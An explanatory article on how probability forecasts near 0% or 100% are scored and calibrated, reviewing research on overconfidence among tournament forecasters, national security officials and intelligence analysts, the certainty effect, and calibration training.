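# Small remaining risks in confident forecasts: training forecasters and eliciting low probabilities from experts

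## What a forecast near 0% or 100% claims, and how it is scored

A probability forecast is a person's estimate, from 0% to 100%, of how likely an event is when its outcome is not yet known. Weather services issue these forecasts every day, and intelligence analysts, engineers and insurers issue them for wars, breakdowns and losses. When a forecast is near either end of the scale, such as 97%, people often plan as if the outcome were certain, but the unlikely outcome happens more often than the forecasters said it would. The mistake is most serious when the unlikely outcome is a disaster, such as a reactor accident or an incident in which an AI system does serious harm.

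Suppose that in January an analyst puts the chance that a certain president will still hold office on 31 December at 97%. The other 3% is the residual probability. Her forecast implies that in about three of every hundred cases that look to her like this one, the president will be gone by the end of the year. It also implies that fair odds on the president leaving are about 32 to 1, so she ought to accept a bet at 40 to 1 that the president will leave. The risk she states is ten times what it would be in a forecast of 99.7%. If the president does lose office in June, that alone does not show that she is a bad forecaster.

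### Calibration

A single forecast is hard to check. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (2013), in *Calibration of probabilities*, a review of research up to 1980, treat a probability as a degree of belief, with no correct value in the world to compare it with. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, give the example of an analyst who gives an election candidate a 70% chance of winning. If the candidate loses, it is hard to tell poor judgment from bad luck. With many 70% forecasts it becomes possible, because one can count how many came true. By the usual definition, given in Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), a person is well calibrated if, over the long run, the share of correct answers among all those assigned a certain probability equals that probability.

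A calibration curve plots that count, with stated probabilities, sorted into bins, on the horizontal axis and the share of events in each bin that happened on the vertical axis. Perfect calibration is the diagonal. Overconfidence makes the curve flatter than the diagonal. Points at the right-hand end sit below the diagonal because events the forecaster called very likely happened less often than stated, and points at the left-hand end sit above it because events called very unlikely happened more often than stated.

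*Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) gives an early example in a table of 85 rain forecasts by the US Weather Bureau. When the forecast was between 0% and 19%, it rained 7% of the time. In the next three bins, it rained 10%, 29% and 40% of the time, and in the top bin, 80% to 100%, it rained only half the time. It rained less often than forecast in all five bins, and the gap was largest when the forecasters were most confident of rain.

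The bottom bin in that table looks well calibrated, but it pools forecasts of 1% with forecasts of 15%, so it could hide the fact that events the forecaster gave a 1% chance happen 5% of the time. Narrower bins help only if there are enough forecasts to fill them, and very small probabilities require a great many. Good calibration also doesn't guarantee skill. Leutbecher (2024), in *Ensemble Verification I*, a training course for weather forecasters, points out that someone who always forecasts the long-run average is perfectly calibrated in a stable climate. Those forecasts give no information about how tomorrow will differ from the average.

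### Odds and log-odds

Near 0% and 100%, odds are a better measure of the difference between forecasts than percentage points. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, *p*/(1 − *p*). A probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99, and 0.1% is odds of 1 to 999. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. They are 0 at 50%, −4.60 at 1% and −6.91 at 0.1%.

Moving from 1% to 0.1% is a change of 0.9 percentage points but 2.31 units of log-odds, the same change in log-odds as moving from 50% to 91%. This comparison matters because evidence multiplies odds. If an observation is ten times as likely when the event won't happen as when it will, it divides the event's odds by ten, whatever they were before. Going from 1% to 0.1% therefore takes evidence about as strong as going from 50% to 91%, though people who would want good grounds for the second change often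 make the first on a feeling.

Working in log-odds can also change small probabilities a lot without anyone much noticing. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, describe how their team, the Good Judgment Project, won a series of forecasting tournaments that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran from 2011 to 2015. The team combined its members' forecasts on the log-odds scale, then raised the resulting odds to a power fitted to the data. A power above 1 moves a forecast toward 0% or 100%, whichever is nearer. For example, a power of 1.5 would raise a forecast of 60% only to 65%, but would cut a forecast of 1% to 0.1%.

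### The Brier score and the log score

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. The obvious formula is a bad one. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) illustrates this with a weather forecaster who earns the probability she gave to whatever happened. If she believes in a 70% chance of sun, 20% of cloud and 10% of rain, honesty earns her 0.54 on average, while a false claim of 100% sun earns her 0.70. A rule is proper if stating one's true belief gives the best expected score. Two proper rules are in wide use. Write *q* for the stated probability of the event:

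- Brier score: (1 − *q*)² if the event happens, *q*² if it does not.
- Log score: −ln *q* if the event happens, −ln(1 − *q*) if it does not.

Both scores are averaged over forecasts, and in this form lower is better. (Brier's own version adds the squared gaps for both outcomes, so it runs from 0 to 2.) The analyst who said 97% gets a Brier score of 0.0009 if the president stays and 0.94 if he goes, and log scores of 0.03 and 3.5. If she had said 100% and been wrong, her Brier score would have been 1, only slightly worse than 0.94, but her log score would have been infinite. Metaculus, a forecasting platform that uses the log score, warns users about the same asymmetry in its *Scores FAQ*. Moving from 99% to 99.9% improves the score by 0.009 if the forecast is right and worsens it by 2.3 if it is wrong.

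If the true chance of an event is 1% and a forecaster says 0.1%, the forecast is ten times too low. With *p* as the true chance and *q* as the forecast, the expected Brier score is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which simplifies to *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². The first term, here 0.0099, does not depend on the forecast. The error adds the second term, which is 0.009 squared, or 0.000081, less than 1% of the total. The expected log score is −*p* ln *q* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*). It worsens from 0.056 for a forecast of 1% to 0.070 for a forecast of 0.1%, an increase of about 0.014, or 25%. The table compares this forecast with others of the same event.

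| Forecast, when the true chance is 1% | Expected Brier score | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.009900 | 0.0560 |
| 0.1% | 0.009981 | 0.0701 |
| 1.9% | 0.009981 | 0.0586 |
| 3% | 0.010300 | 0.0652 |
| 0% | 0.010000 | infinite |

Forecasts of 0.1% and 1.9% miss the true chance by the same distance in opposite directions, so their Brier scores are identical. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) shows that this holds in general, and recommends the log score where decisions depend on high-impact, low-probability events. In the last two rows, a forecast of 0% gets a better Brier score than 3%, even though the event happens one time in a hundred. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) shows that, for any true chance below one half, a forecast of zero has a better expected Brier score than any forecast more than twice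 the true chance. The paper's example is a true chance of 0.001, comparable to the estimated probability of a sizeable earthquake near L'Aquila in the days before one struck.

In *The problem with the Brier score*, Jewson (2018) argues for abandoning the score because of how it ranks very small forecasts. If the true chance is 1 in 1,000, it ranks a forecast of zero above one of 1 in 400, which most people would call a decent attempt at a very small number. He concedes that his case rests on intuition, not proof. Serafini and colleagues would choose a score according to its use, and suggest that the log score may be right for alarm systems, where overconfidence can put lives at risk. Their view seems better, because the Brier score works for questions in the middle of the range and Jewson's objection matters only when someone intends to rely on forecasts near 0% or 100%.

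Training with Brier scores gives forecasters almost no feedback about tail probabilities. Understating a 1% risk tenfold on a thousand separate questions adds an expected total of only 0.081 to the penalty, while a single forecast of 60% for something that then happens receives a penalty of 0.16. Brier wrote that a forecaster who puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them is fooling nobody but himself. He was right about ordinary rain forecasts, but for an event with a 1% chance, forecasting zero adds only 0.0001 to the expected penalty.

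Most of the evidence on good forecasters comes from contests of this kind. IARPA used the Brier score to define success in its tournaments, and Mellers and colleagues credit their victory to learning sooner than their rivals how to move forecasts closer to the correct end of the scale. Friedman and colleagues report that 19% of the 888,328 forecasts in the project's data were exactly 0% or 100%. They chose the Brier score as their main measure partly because a single wrong forecast among those would have made the log score infinite. It is unclear whether the scoring encouraged the zeros, since many may have been on questions that were nearly decided. The Brier score is still the standard. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, rescales it into an index on which 100% is perfect foresight, for use in ForecastBench, a benchmark that ranks AI models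 and human forecasters. On that index, the tenfold error in the example lowers a forecaster's score from 90.05% to 90.01%.

Under the log score, a forecast of 0 or 1 that turns out wrong receives an infinite penalty. *Decoding the Atmosphere* (Lawson, Potvin and Nelson, 2024) notes that users have to clip such forecasts to avoid this, and that where to clip is a subjective choice. Metaculus accepts only forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9%, so a forecaster there cannot express a risk of 1 in 10,000. Weather forecasters also have to adjust a forecast of 0 when they run a model ten times and no run produces a storm. Leutbecher's course teaches them never to forecast 0 or 1 unless they are really certain, and gives a formula that puts the chance of a storm after ten such runs at 6%.

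Scores are harder to trust when a forecast gives probabilities for the whole range of values a quantity could take, such as the height of a flood. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) extends earlier proofs that proper scoring rules, including the log score, cannot reliably measure whether such a forecast describes extreme values correctly. This result does not apply to yes-or-no questions, such as whether the flood will exceed a given height. For those questions, the log score can distinguish a forecast of 1% from one of 0.1%, given enough outcomes.

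### Three ways to get a small risk wrong

People go wrong about small probabilities in different ways, and a remedy for one error can make another worse.

One mistake is to drop the risk to zero, so that the forecaster stops considering the outcome. *Rare and severe event forecast verification* (Ebert and Milne, 2022) reprints the classic case, a set of tornado forecasts that Finley made in the spring of 1884. Of 2,803 yes-or-no forecasts, 28 correctly predicted a tornado, 72 were false alarms, 23 missed a tornado and 2,680 correctly predicted none. Finley was right 96.6% of the time. If he had always forecast "no tornado", he would have been right 98.2% of the time but would never have warned anyone of a tornado.

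Another error is misjudging the order of magnitude. The forecaster acknowledges the risk but writes 0.1% where 1% would be right, or the reverse. The forecast doesn't look careless, but anyone who multiplies it by the size of the harm will get an expected harm that is off by a factor of ten.

The remaining error is inflation, in which a risk of 0.1% starts to feel like 5% because someone has asked about the outcome or described in detail how it could happen. Exercises that make people list overlooked ways for a system to fail are a natural remedy for dropped risks, but they can also cause inflation. When the true chance is 0.1%, forecasting 5% instead adds 0.0024 to the expected Brier penalty, while forecasting zero adds only 0.000001. Under the log score, forecasting 5% adds about 0.046, while forecasting zero makes the expected penalty infinite. A training programme or contest can therefore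 favour one of these errors over another through its choice of score.

### What "remote" and "almost certain" stand for

Many official forecasts are given in words, not numbers. Mellers and colleagues recall that before the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion, the US joint chiefs of staff put the chance of success at about 30% but told President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance", which he took to mean better odds. In his CIA essay *Words of Estimative Probability*, Sherman Kent tried to tie such phrases to numbers. In one example, he uses "almost certainly" where the evidence makes about 90 percent of the case.

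The present US scale is tighter. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sets rules for American intelligence agencies, and its *Analytic Standards* (2015) uses "almost no chance" or "remote" for probabilities of 1% to 5%, and "almost certain" or "nearly certain" for 95% to 99%. Another official American scale, which Friedman and colleagues also examine, divides the range into seven equal parts, so "remote" covers 0% to 14%. Analysts may not follow these scales closely. A former analyst writes in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, that only a tiny percentage of the thousands of assessments he wrote or edited used the ODNI framework.

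The width of the end categories affects accuracy. Friedman and colleagues took numerical forecasts from the Good Judgment Project and rounded each to the middle of its verbal category. For superforecasters, the top 2% of participants each year, rounding worsened the average Brier score by 6% on the ODNI scale and by 40% on the scale of seven equal parts. Among all forecasters, the effect near the ends was mixed. Rounding everything between 0% and 14% to the middle of that band improved their median log score by 7.5%, presumably because it raised forecasts that had been too close to zero.

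Even the narrower scale goes no lower than 1%. An analyst who puts a risk at 0.1% has no official word for it, and if she uses "remote" she overstates her own estimate at least tenfold.

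## How often near-certain forecasts turn out wrong, and why

In 1977 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published *Knowing with Certainty*, a series of experiments on how often people are wrong when they feel sure of an answer. In one experiment, 66 people looked at 106 pairs of causes of death, picked the more common cause in each pair and wrote down the odds that they had picked correctly. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, a probability of about 99%, they were right 73% of the time. At 1,000 to 1 they were right 81% of the time. At 1,000,000 to 1 they were right 90% of the time, which means they were wrong once in ten answers, when a well-calibrated person would be wrong about once in a million.

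People were right more often when they gave odds of a million to one than when they gave a hundred to one, so the long odds carried some information. But the stated odds were ten thousand times longer, while the actual odds of being right rose from about 2.7 to 1 to 9 to 1, a little more than threefold. In a further experiment, participants were willing to stake money on their odds, so they do not seem to have been exaggerating for effect.

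### Forecasts in a tournament

The people in the 1977 experiments answered quiz questions in a laboratory and had no track record to protect. The Good Judgment Project's forecasters predicted real events, and the project scored them continually. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analysed 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 of them made over three years. The forecasts covered 344 questions, such as "Will the United Nations General Assembly recognize a Palestinian state by 30 September 2011?" The researchers checked how often the outcome that a forecaster thought most likely came about.

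On average, the forecasters were 65.4% sure and were right 63.3% of the time, so they were overconfident by 2.1 percentage points (the paper's abstract gives 3). Both figures are well below the 9 points that Moore and colleagues cite from a review of earlier studies. They also cite a long study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, in which political experts were overconfident by 12 points on average and by more than 20 when they made long-range forecasts in their own fields.

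The average obscures the overconfidence at the top of the scale. Forecasts of 95% came true 90% of the time, but forecasts of 100%, which made up 7.8% of the total, came true only 84% of the time. Forecasters who rated themselves experts on a question were about as well calibrated as those who didn't.

Many of the worst forecasts came early. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) found that, over the first two years, forecasts of 100% were right about 70% of the time in the first fifth of a question's life and about 90% of the time in the last fifth. They attribute the errors to a lack of updating. Moore and colleagues see the early errors as gambles on a spectacular score. A proper scoring rule gives no reason to gamble, but the project also ranked its forecasters on leaderboards, and someone who wants to finish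 first may do better by taking risks than by reporting honest probabilities.

Published figures differ on how often 95% forecasts come true. The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, cites the 2014 paper for a figure of about 85%, while the figure in the three-year data is 90%. The two papers cover different years and sort the forecasts differently. On either figure, the error rate was two or three times the 5% that the forecasts implied.

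An unlikely outcome can also happen when nobody has made a mistake. In September 2011 the tournament asked whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill at least one civilian before the end of the year. The best forecasters started at roughly 20%, in line with how often such incidents had happened in past four-month periods, and lowered their estimates as the weeks went by. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. If the risk was 20% over four months and spread evenly, the remaining risk was about 4% by then, so a forecaster who said 4% that morning may have been perfectly calibrated.

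### National security officials

Friedman collected the largest public set of probability judgments by national security professionals. Between 2015 and 2023 he surveyed 1,894 officials at the NATO Defense College, the US National War College, the Canadian Forces College and the Norwegian Defence Intelligence School. They came from more than forty countries, and 73% were serving military officers. In most cohorts more than 90% of those eligible took part, which is rare in surveys of officials. Each person estimated the probability that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, for 63,130 judgments in all. Most statements concerned present facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Others were forecasts, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022.

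Statements that the officials gave an 80% chance were true 55% of the time, those given 90% were true 57% of the time, and those given 95% were true 62% of the time. From 80% to 95%, the stated odds rise almost fivefold, from 4 to 1 to 19 to 1, but the actual odds rose by only a third. Officials claimed complete certainty 6,835 times, by answering 0% or 100%, and were wrong in more than 25% of those cases.

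Statements the officials thought likely were true more often than statements they thought unlikely, but their overconfidence roughly cancelled the benefit of this knowledge. Their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.250 they would have earned by answering 50% to everything, and 68% of them scored worse than 0.250. Friedman calculates that 96% would have scored better if they had been less certain in every one of their judgments. All nineteen cohorts were overconfident, and so were both soldiers and civilians, and both men and women. A group of 775 people recruited online, who took the same survey as one of the war college cohorts, was about as overconfident as the officials.

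Some officials answered in words from the scale that US intelligence agencies then used. When they called a statement "almost certain", it was false 32% of the time. When they gave it a "remote chance", it was true 12% of the time. Numerical answers also leaned towards "true", with larger errors at 90% than at 10%. Statements given a 10% chance were true 32% of the time, a gap of 22 points, while the gap for statements given a 90% chance was 33 points. This could happen because the survey contained more false statements than true ones, but Friedman also gave opposite versions of the same statement to different people, and they still leaned towards "true".

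The table compares figures for near-certain judgments. The last column divides the share that were wrong by the share expected to be wrong at the stated probability.

| Judgments | Stated chance of being right | Share right | Errors, as a multiple of the stated rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes of death, 1977 | 99% (100 to 1) | 73% | 27 |
| Causes of death, 1977 | 99.9% (1,000 to 1) | 81% | 190 |
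| Causes of death, 1977 | 99.9999% (1,000,000 to 1) | 90% | 100,000 |
| Good Judgment Project, as cited by Friedman | 95% | 85% | 3 |
| Good Judgment Project, Moore and colleagues | 95% | 90% | 2 |
| Good Judgment Project, Moore and colleagues | 100% | 84% | none allowed for |
| National security officials, Friedman | 95% | 62% | 8 |
| National security officials, Friedman | 100% (including answers of 0%) | under 75% | none allowed for |

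Friedman's surveys measured quick intuitions. Officials spent a few seconds on a statement about, for example, oil exports, whereas an intelligence agency spends several weeks drafting and reviewing an assessment. The officials were even more overconfident about forecasts than about facts, although Friedman could not make the two sets equally difficult.

### Analysts who were not confident enough

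The best evidence on the other side comes from real intelligence reports. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) collected 1,514 forecasts written between 2005 and 2011 by 15 Middle East and Africa analysts in the Canadian government's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat. The analysts gave each forecast a probability from 0/10 to 10/10 in internal drafts, and outside experts later coded the outcomes.

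The analysts put 94% of their forecasts on the correct side of 50%. Their main fault was underconfidence. Events they called likely happened more often than they forecast, and events they called unlikely happened less often. Mandel and Barnes corrected for this by raising the odds of each forecast to a power, as the Good Judgment Project did with its combined forecasts. A power of 2.2 fitted best, turning a forecast of 90% into about 99% and one of 10% into about 1%. On the analysts' own scale, the nearest equivalent was to read "9 out of 10" as certain and "1 out of 10" as impossible.

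Underconfidence was greater on harder questions and on questions that mattered more to policymakers. In laboratory studies, by contrast, people are usually most overconfident when questions are hard. Mandel and Barnes suggest that the analysts were cautious because they had to defend their judgments to managers and sceptical readers, and knew the consequences of a mistake. In a follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), Mandel and Barnes converted 2,013 forecasts from words into numbers. These too were well calibrated but underconfident, and the data did not support the idea that the analysts did well mainly because their topics were easy.

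The Canadian result is strong evidence that overconfidence is not inevitable, but weaker evidence about tail probabilities. The scale had no step between 9 and 10 out of 10, so an analyst who thought an outcome 97% likely had to choose 90% or 100%. If cautious analysts chose 90%, the scale would have caused some of the underconfidence. The analysts also worded their own forecasts, whereas Friedman's officials answered set survey questions. Mandel and Barnes excluded about a fifth of the numerical forecasts because the wording was too vague for coders to determine the outcome. When they counted those cases as partly or wholly undecided, the average Brier score worsened from 0.074 to 0.090, which is still good.

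Other records of intelligence work are mixed. Friedman reports two studies. In one, 199 judgments on nuclear proliferation in US National Intelligence Estimates were quite overconfident at first but improved over the years. In the other, 99 American forecasts were overconfident on some subjects and underconfident on others. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* reports that analysts have also shown underconfidence in experimental tasks, and criticizes their training for focusing on overconfidence.

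### Is overconfidence an artefact?

Since the early 1990s, some psychologists have argued that much of the overconfidence in such studies comes from how researchers choose questions and analyse answers.

Some studies of probability judgment find that people are overconfident, while others find that they are too cautious. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, argue that both patterns can appear in the same data if people's underlying judgments are perfectly calibrated but the numbers they write down contain random error.

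Suppose a forecaster answers 400 questions. Her real judgment is 90% on 300 of them and 99% on the other 100, and both judgments are perfectly calibrated. On one question in five, she writes the other number by mistake. She will then write "99%" 140 times, 80 times as intended and 60 times by mistake. About 133 of those 140 outcomes will happen, which is 95%. Her 99% forecasts are therefore wrong five times as often as they should be, though she has no bias. Her 90% forecasts stay close to accurate, since about 91% of them come true. The errors affect the 99% forecasts more because she has more questions at 90% than at 99%, so more mistakes raise a forecast than lower one.

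An analyst who sorts the same answers by true chance would call the forecaster underconfident, because her answers averaged 97.2% on the 100 questions where the true chance was 99%.

The other argument concerns the choice of questions. As Moore and colleagues recount, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and others hold that artificial and unfamiliar tasks make overconfidence look worse than it is. Quiz writers like questions on which a sensible rule of thumb gives the wrong answer. For example, if only one of two cities has a famous football team, most people who know this will guess that it is the larger city. They will usually be right, but a quiz writer looks for the exceptions. In a 1991 experiment, Gigerenzer and two colleagues drew German cities at random and asked people which city in each pair had more inhabitants. People were about 71% confident and about 72% correct. On an ordinary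 set of general-knowledge questions, they were 67% confident and 53% correct.

Both arguments have merit, but neither refutes the evidence. Harvey (1997) objected that those who blame random error seem to use "overconfidence" to mean something quite different from what cognitive psychologists had set out to explain. This dispute is about why a person writes 99%, and someone relying on the forecast will be misled equally often whether the cause is bias or noise. The cause does matter for the remedy, because averaging several people's judgments cancels random errors but leaves any bias they share.

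Noise is also unlikely to explain the largest gaps. When Friedman's officials answered 0% or 100%, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. If their underlying judgments were well calibrated, they must have been less than 75% confident, on average, when they gave those answers. Reporting errors that large, repeated across thousands of answers, would themselves be a serious fault.

Hard questions probably account for more of Friedman's 33-point gap. The survey was so hard that two-thirds of senior officials did worse than they would have by answering 50% to every question. Several of its statements seem likely to mislead a half-informed person, such as one that Saudi Arabia exports more oil than all other countries combined. The tournament questions were hard too. IARPA avoided questions whose outcomes it thought less than 10% or more than 90% likely, so anyone who gave 99% to a new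 question was disagreeing with the people who had chosen it. In everyday life, many 99% forecasts concern things that really are almost certain, so a representative sample of them would be wrong less often.

The remaining overconfidence is modest on average and larger at the ends of the scale. Among people who received regular scores, average overconfidence was only 2 or 3 points, and the Canadian analysts had none. But when the scored forecasters gave a probability of 95%, the unlikely outcome still happened two to three times as often as it should have, and when they claimed certainty, they were wrong about one time in six. If a forecaster with no track record says 95%, a reader should probably allow at least 10% for the other outcome. These studies are much less helpful for smaller risks because, apart from the odds in the 1977 experiments, none of these figures separates a forecast of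 99% from one of 99.9%.

### What readers do with a published probability

A forecast can also become more certain after the forecaster issues it. Before the 2016 US presidential election, which Hillary Clinton lost, several news sites published daily estimates of her chance of winning. On the last day, FiveThirtyEight put it at 71% and the Huffington Post at 98%.

In *Projecting Confidence* (2020), the political scientists Sean Westwood, Solomon Messing and Yphtach Lelkes studied how the public interprets such numbers. In an experiment, they showed some people each candidate's expected share of the vote and others each candidate's chance of winning. Those who saw the chance of winning became more certain about who would win, and many were confused about what the number meant.

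Readers who are used to polls may mistake a candidate's chance of winning for her share of the vote. Suppose that polls put a candidate at 52% in a two-person race, and that the forecaster expects her final share to fall within 2 points of that about two-thirds of the time. Her chance of winning is then about 84%. The race is close, but a reader who took 84% to be her share of the vote would expect a landslide.

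Westwood, Messing and Lelkes also ran a game in which casting a vote cost money, and people voted less when the stated odds made the result look settled. In survey data from 2016, they found that Democrats and independents were unusually confident of a decisive result, and that people with such confidence were less likely to report having voted. The survey finding is only a correlation, and people who care little about an election may both assume it is decided and stay home. The experiments, which are better evidence, show that a probability of winning can make a race feel more settled than a vote share does, but they do not establish how readers would treat a risk of 1% or 2%.

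### The pull of certainty

Near-certain forecasts may turn out wrong partly because of how people value certainty. In *Prospect Theory* (1979), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked 72 people to choose between two hypothetical prizes, in Israeli pounds: a sure 2,400, or a gamble with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. The gamble was worth slightly more on average, 2,409, but 82% took the sure prize.

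The same people then chose between a 34% chance of 2,400 and a 33% chance of 2,500, and 83% of them preferred the 2,500. The second choice is the first one with a 66% chance of 2,400 removed from both sides. Write *u* for how much a person values a prize, and set the value of nothing at zero. Anyone who takes the sure prize in the first choice must have

*u*(2,400) > 0.33 *u*(2,500) + 0.66 *u*(2,400),

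and subtracting 0.66 *u*(2,400) from each side gives

0.34 *u*(2,400) > 0.33 *u*(2,500).

That person should then prefer the 34% chance of 2,400, but most people chose the other gamble. They gave far more weight to the one-point difference between 99% and certainty than to the one between 33% and 34%. Kahneman and Tversky called this the certainty effect.

Kahneman and Tversky argued that people handle extreme probabilities erratically, which would explain why the participants took a 1% chance of getting nothing very seriously, yet people treat a 97% forecast as settled. In their account, people simplify a choice before weighing it, partly by rounding the numbers and discarding very unlikely outcomes. If they keep the 1%, they give it too much weight. If they discard it, they treat 99% as 100% and give it all the extra value they attach to certainty. Someone who reads a gamble with its 1%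 printed on the page is likely to keep it in mind, but someone who hears that an operation "will almost certainly work" can more easily ignore the remaining risk.

The extra value people place on certainty may also affect forecasters. If a client values an increase from 99% to 100% far more than any other one-point increase, an adviser gains by forecasting 100%, whether or not the evidence supports it.

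Another of Kahneman and Tversky's experiments comes closer to a common forecasting mistake. They described a two-stage game to 141 people. The game had a 75% chance of ending at the first stage with no prize. Anyone who reached the second stage would get either a sure 3,000 or an 80% chance of 4,000, but had to choose between them before the game began. Most people (78%) chose the 3,000. Overall, the game offered a 25% chance of 3,000 or a 20% chance of 4,000, and when Kahneman and Tversky presented the choice that way, 65% of people preferred the 4,000. In the two-stage version, most people seem to have ignored the first stage and treated the 3,000 as certain, though they had only a 25% chance of getting it.

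A forecaster can do the same with an assumption. The analyst who gives a president a 97% chance of staying in office may have assumed that his coalition will hold, and estimated only his chance of surviving if it does. If there is a 5% chance that the coalition breaks up, and he would probably fall if it did, his overall chance of losing office should be more than twice the 3% she allowed. The experiments involved imaginary money, though, and did not measure how often forecasters reason this way.

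### Risks that people learn about from experience

People often learn risks by watching what happens, with no stated probability to round, as an engineer does after running a pump for years or a driver does on a familiar road. Ralph Hertwig, Greg Barron, Elke Weber and Ido Erev compared learning from experience with learning from descriptions in *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004). Fifty students read descriptions of pairs of gambles. Another fifty saw two buttons on a screen, each drawing an outcome from one of the gambles, and could press them as often as they liked before making one choice that counted.

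In one problem, the students could accept a certain loss of 3 points or take a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble's average loss is slightly larger, at 3.2 points. Of the students who read the description, 64% accepted the certain loss, compared with only 28% of those who learned by sampling. Across six such problems, the two groups' choices differed by 36 percentage points on average. People who read about rare events acted as if those events were more likely than stated, while people who learned by sampling acted as if they were less likely.

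Small samples explain much of the gap. The median student pressed the buttons 15 times, or about seven times per button. The chance of missing a 10% outcome in all seven draws is 0.9⁷, or 48%, so nearly half of the students who drew seven times would never have seen the large loss before choosing. Hertwig and his colleagues also found that recent draws influenced choices more than earlier ones, so a student who had seen the loss early on could still give it too little weight.

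The problem grows as the event becomes rarer. If an event has a 1% chance on each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing none in *n* trials is 0.99ⁿ. For 50 trials this is 0.605, so among a hundred people who each watch 50 trials, about 60 will never see the event. About 31 will see it once, which makes it look like a 2% risk, and about 9 will see it twice or more. Nobody's own record will show a rate of 1%, even though the average over all hundred people is correct. It takes 69 trials before a person is more likely than not to have seen the event, and 299 before the chance of having seen it reaches 95%. For a risk of 0.1%, reaching 95% takes nearly 3,000 trials.

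Fifty uneventful trials are only weak evidence that a risk is small. They have a 60.5% chance if the risk per trial is 1% and a 95.1% chance if it is 0.1%, so they shift the odds between those two possibilities by a factor of only 1.6 in favour of the smaller risk. A tenfold shift would take about 255 uneventful trials. Even if the risk were nearly 6% per trial, one person in twenty would see no event in 50 trials.

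The same arithmetic applies to forecasters who try to judge themselves by their results. Suppose a forecaster says 99% on fifty separate questions, but outcomes like those happen 97% of the time. She is wrong three times as often as she thinks, but she still has a 22% chance of getting all fifty right.

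## The case for training forecasters

Forecasters who learn little from their own records might learn more if someone else kept the records and explained them. Few employers do this. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman reports that feedback on probability judgments was new to every group of officials he surveyed. US intelligence agencies have traditionally resisted collecting data on their own accuracy, arguing that it could expose analysts to excessive criticism.

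An official can make 95% forecasts for a whole career without learning how often they fail. Tetlock found that experts tend to take credit for their successes and explain away their failures. On this view, overconfidence is a habit that lasts because nobody corrects it. If so, people should improve once they see their results and learn what they mean.

Early research gave this view some support. Perceptronics' *The Psychology of Confidence* (1983), the final report of a research programme for the US Office of Naval Research, reviewed attempts to reduce overconfidence. Higher stakes, clearer instructions and simple warnings made no difference, but intensive training with prompt personal feedback worked. The best-calibrated groups also tend to be those that learn their results quickly. Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts'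 judgments*, give weather forecasters, racetrack bettors and experienced bridge players as examples.

### A training session, step by step

Kelly and Mandel tested a three-to-four-hour commercial course from the firm Hubbard Decision Research, with six video modules and six tests. In a test, a trainee marks statements true or false, such as "Mars is farther from Earth than Venus is," and gives the chance that each answer is right, from 50% for a pure guess to 100%. She then sees the correct answers and compares the number she got right with the number her confidence implied.

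Suppose a forecaster gave ten answers a probability of 90% and another ten a probability of 60%. She should have about nine right in the first group and six in the second. If she has seven and six, the shortfall is in her 90% answers, and her calibration curve shows 70% correct at 90% confidence. The next time she feels equally sure, she can write 80%, finish the test and see whether the point on the curve has moved. Ten answers are too few to establish that she is overconfident, because a perfectly calibrated person would get seven or fewer right about one time in fourteen. Perceptronics warns that small samples can give people unreliable feedback for this reason.

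The trainee also learns to check a probability before committing to it by imagining two games, each with a $1,000 prize. In one she wins if her answer is right, and in the other she spins a wheel that pays out with a chance equal to her stated probability. If she has written 90% and would rather spin the wheel, she is less than 90% sure and should lower the number. If she would rather bet on her answer, she should raise the number. She keeps adjusting it until she has no preference between the games. The trainers then have her assume that her answer is wrong and explain why, a technique that also works without any training.

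Other questions ask for a range, such as the earliest and latest years between which she is 90% sure Shakespeare was born. About eighteen of twenty such ranges should contain the answer. The trainers say that anyone with fewer than fourteen is probably overconfident. This standard is lenient, because someone whose "90%" ranges contain the answer only 75% of the time would reach fourteen in about four out of five tests. A perfectly calibrated person would fall short in only about one test in 400.

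### Quick gains with limited reach

The six tests in that course total 200 questions. In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave people eleven sessions of 200 questions each, with comprehensive feedback after every session. The participants improved a good deal, almost entirely after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with three sessions showed the same pattern. The gain carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others.

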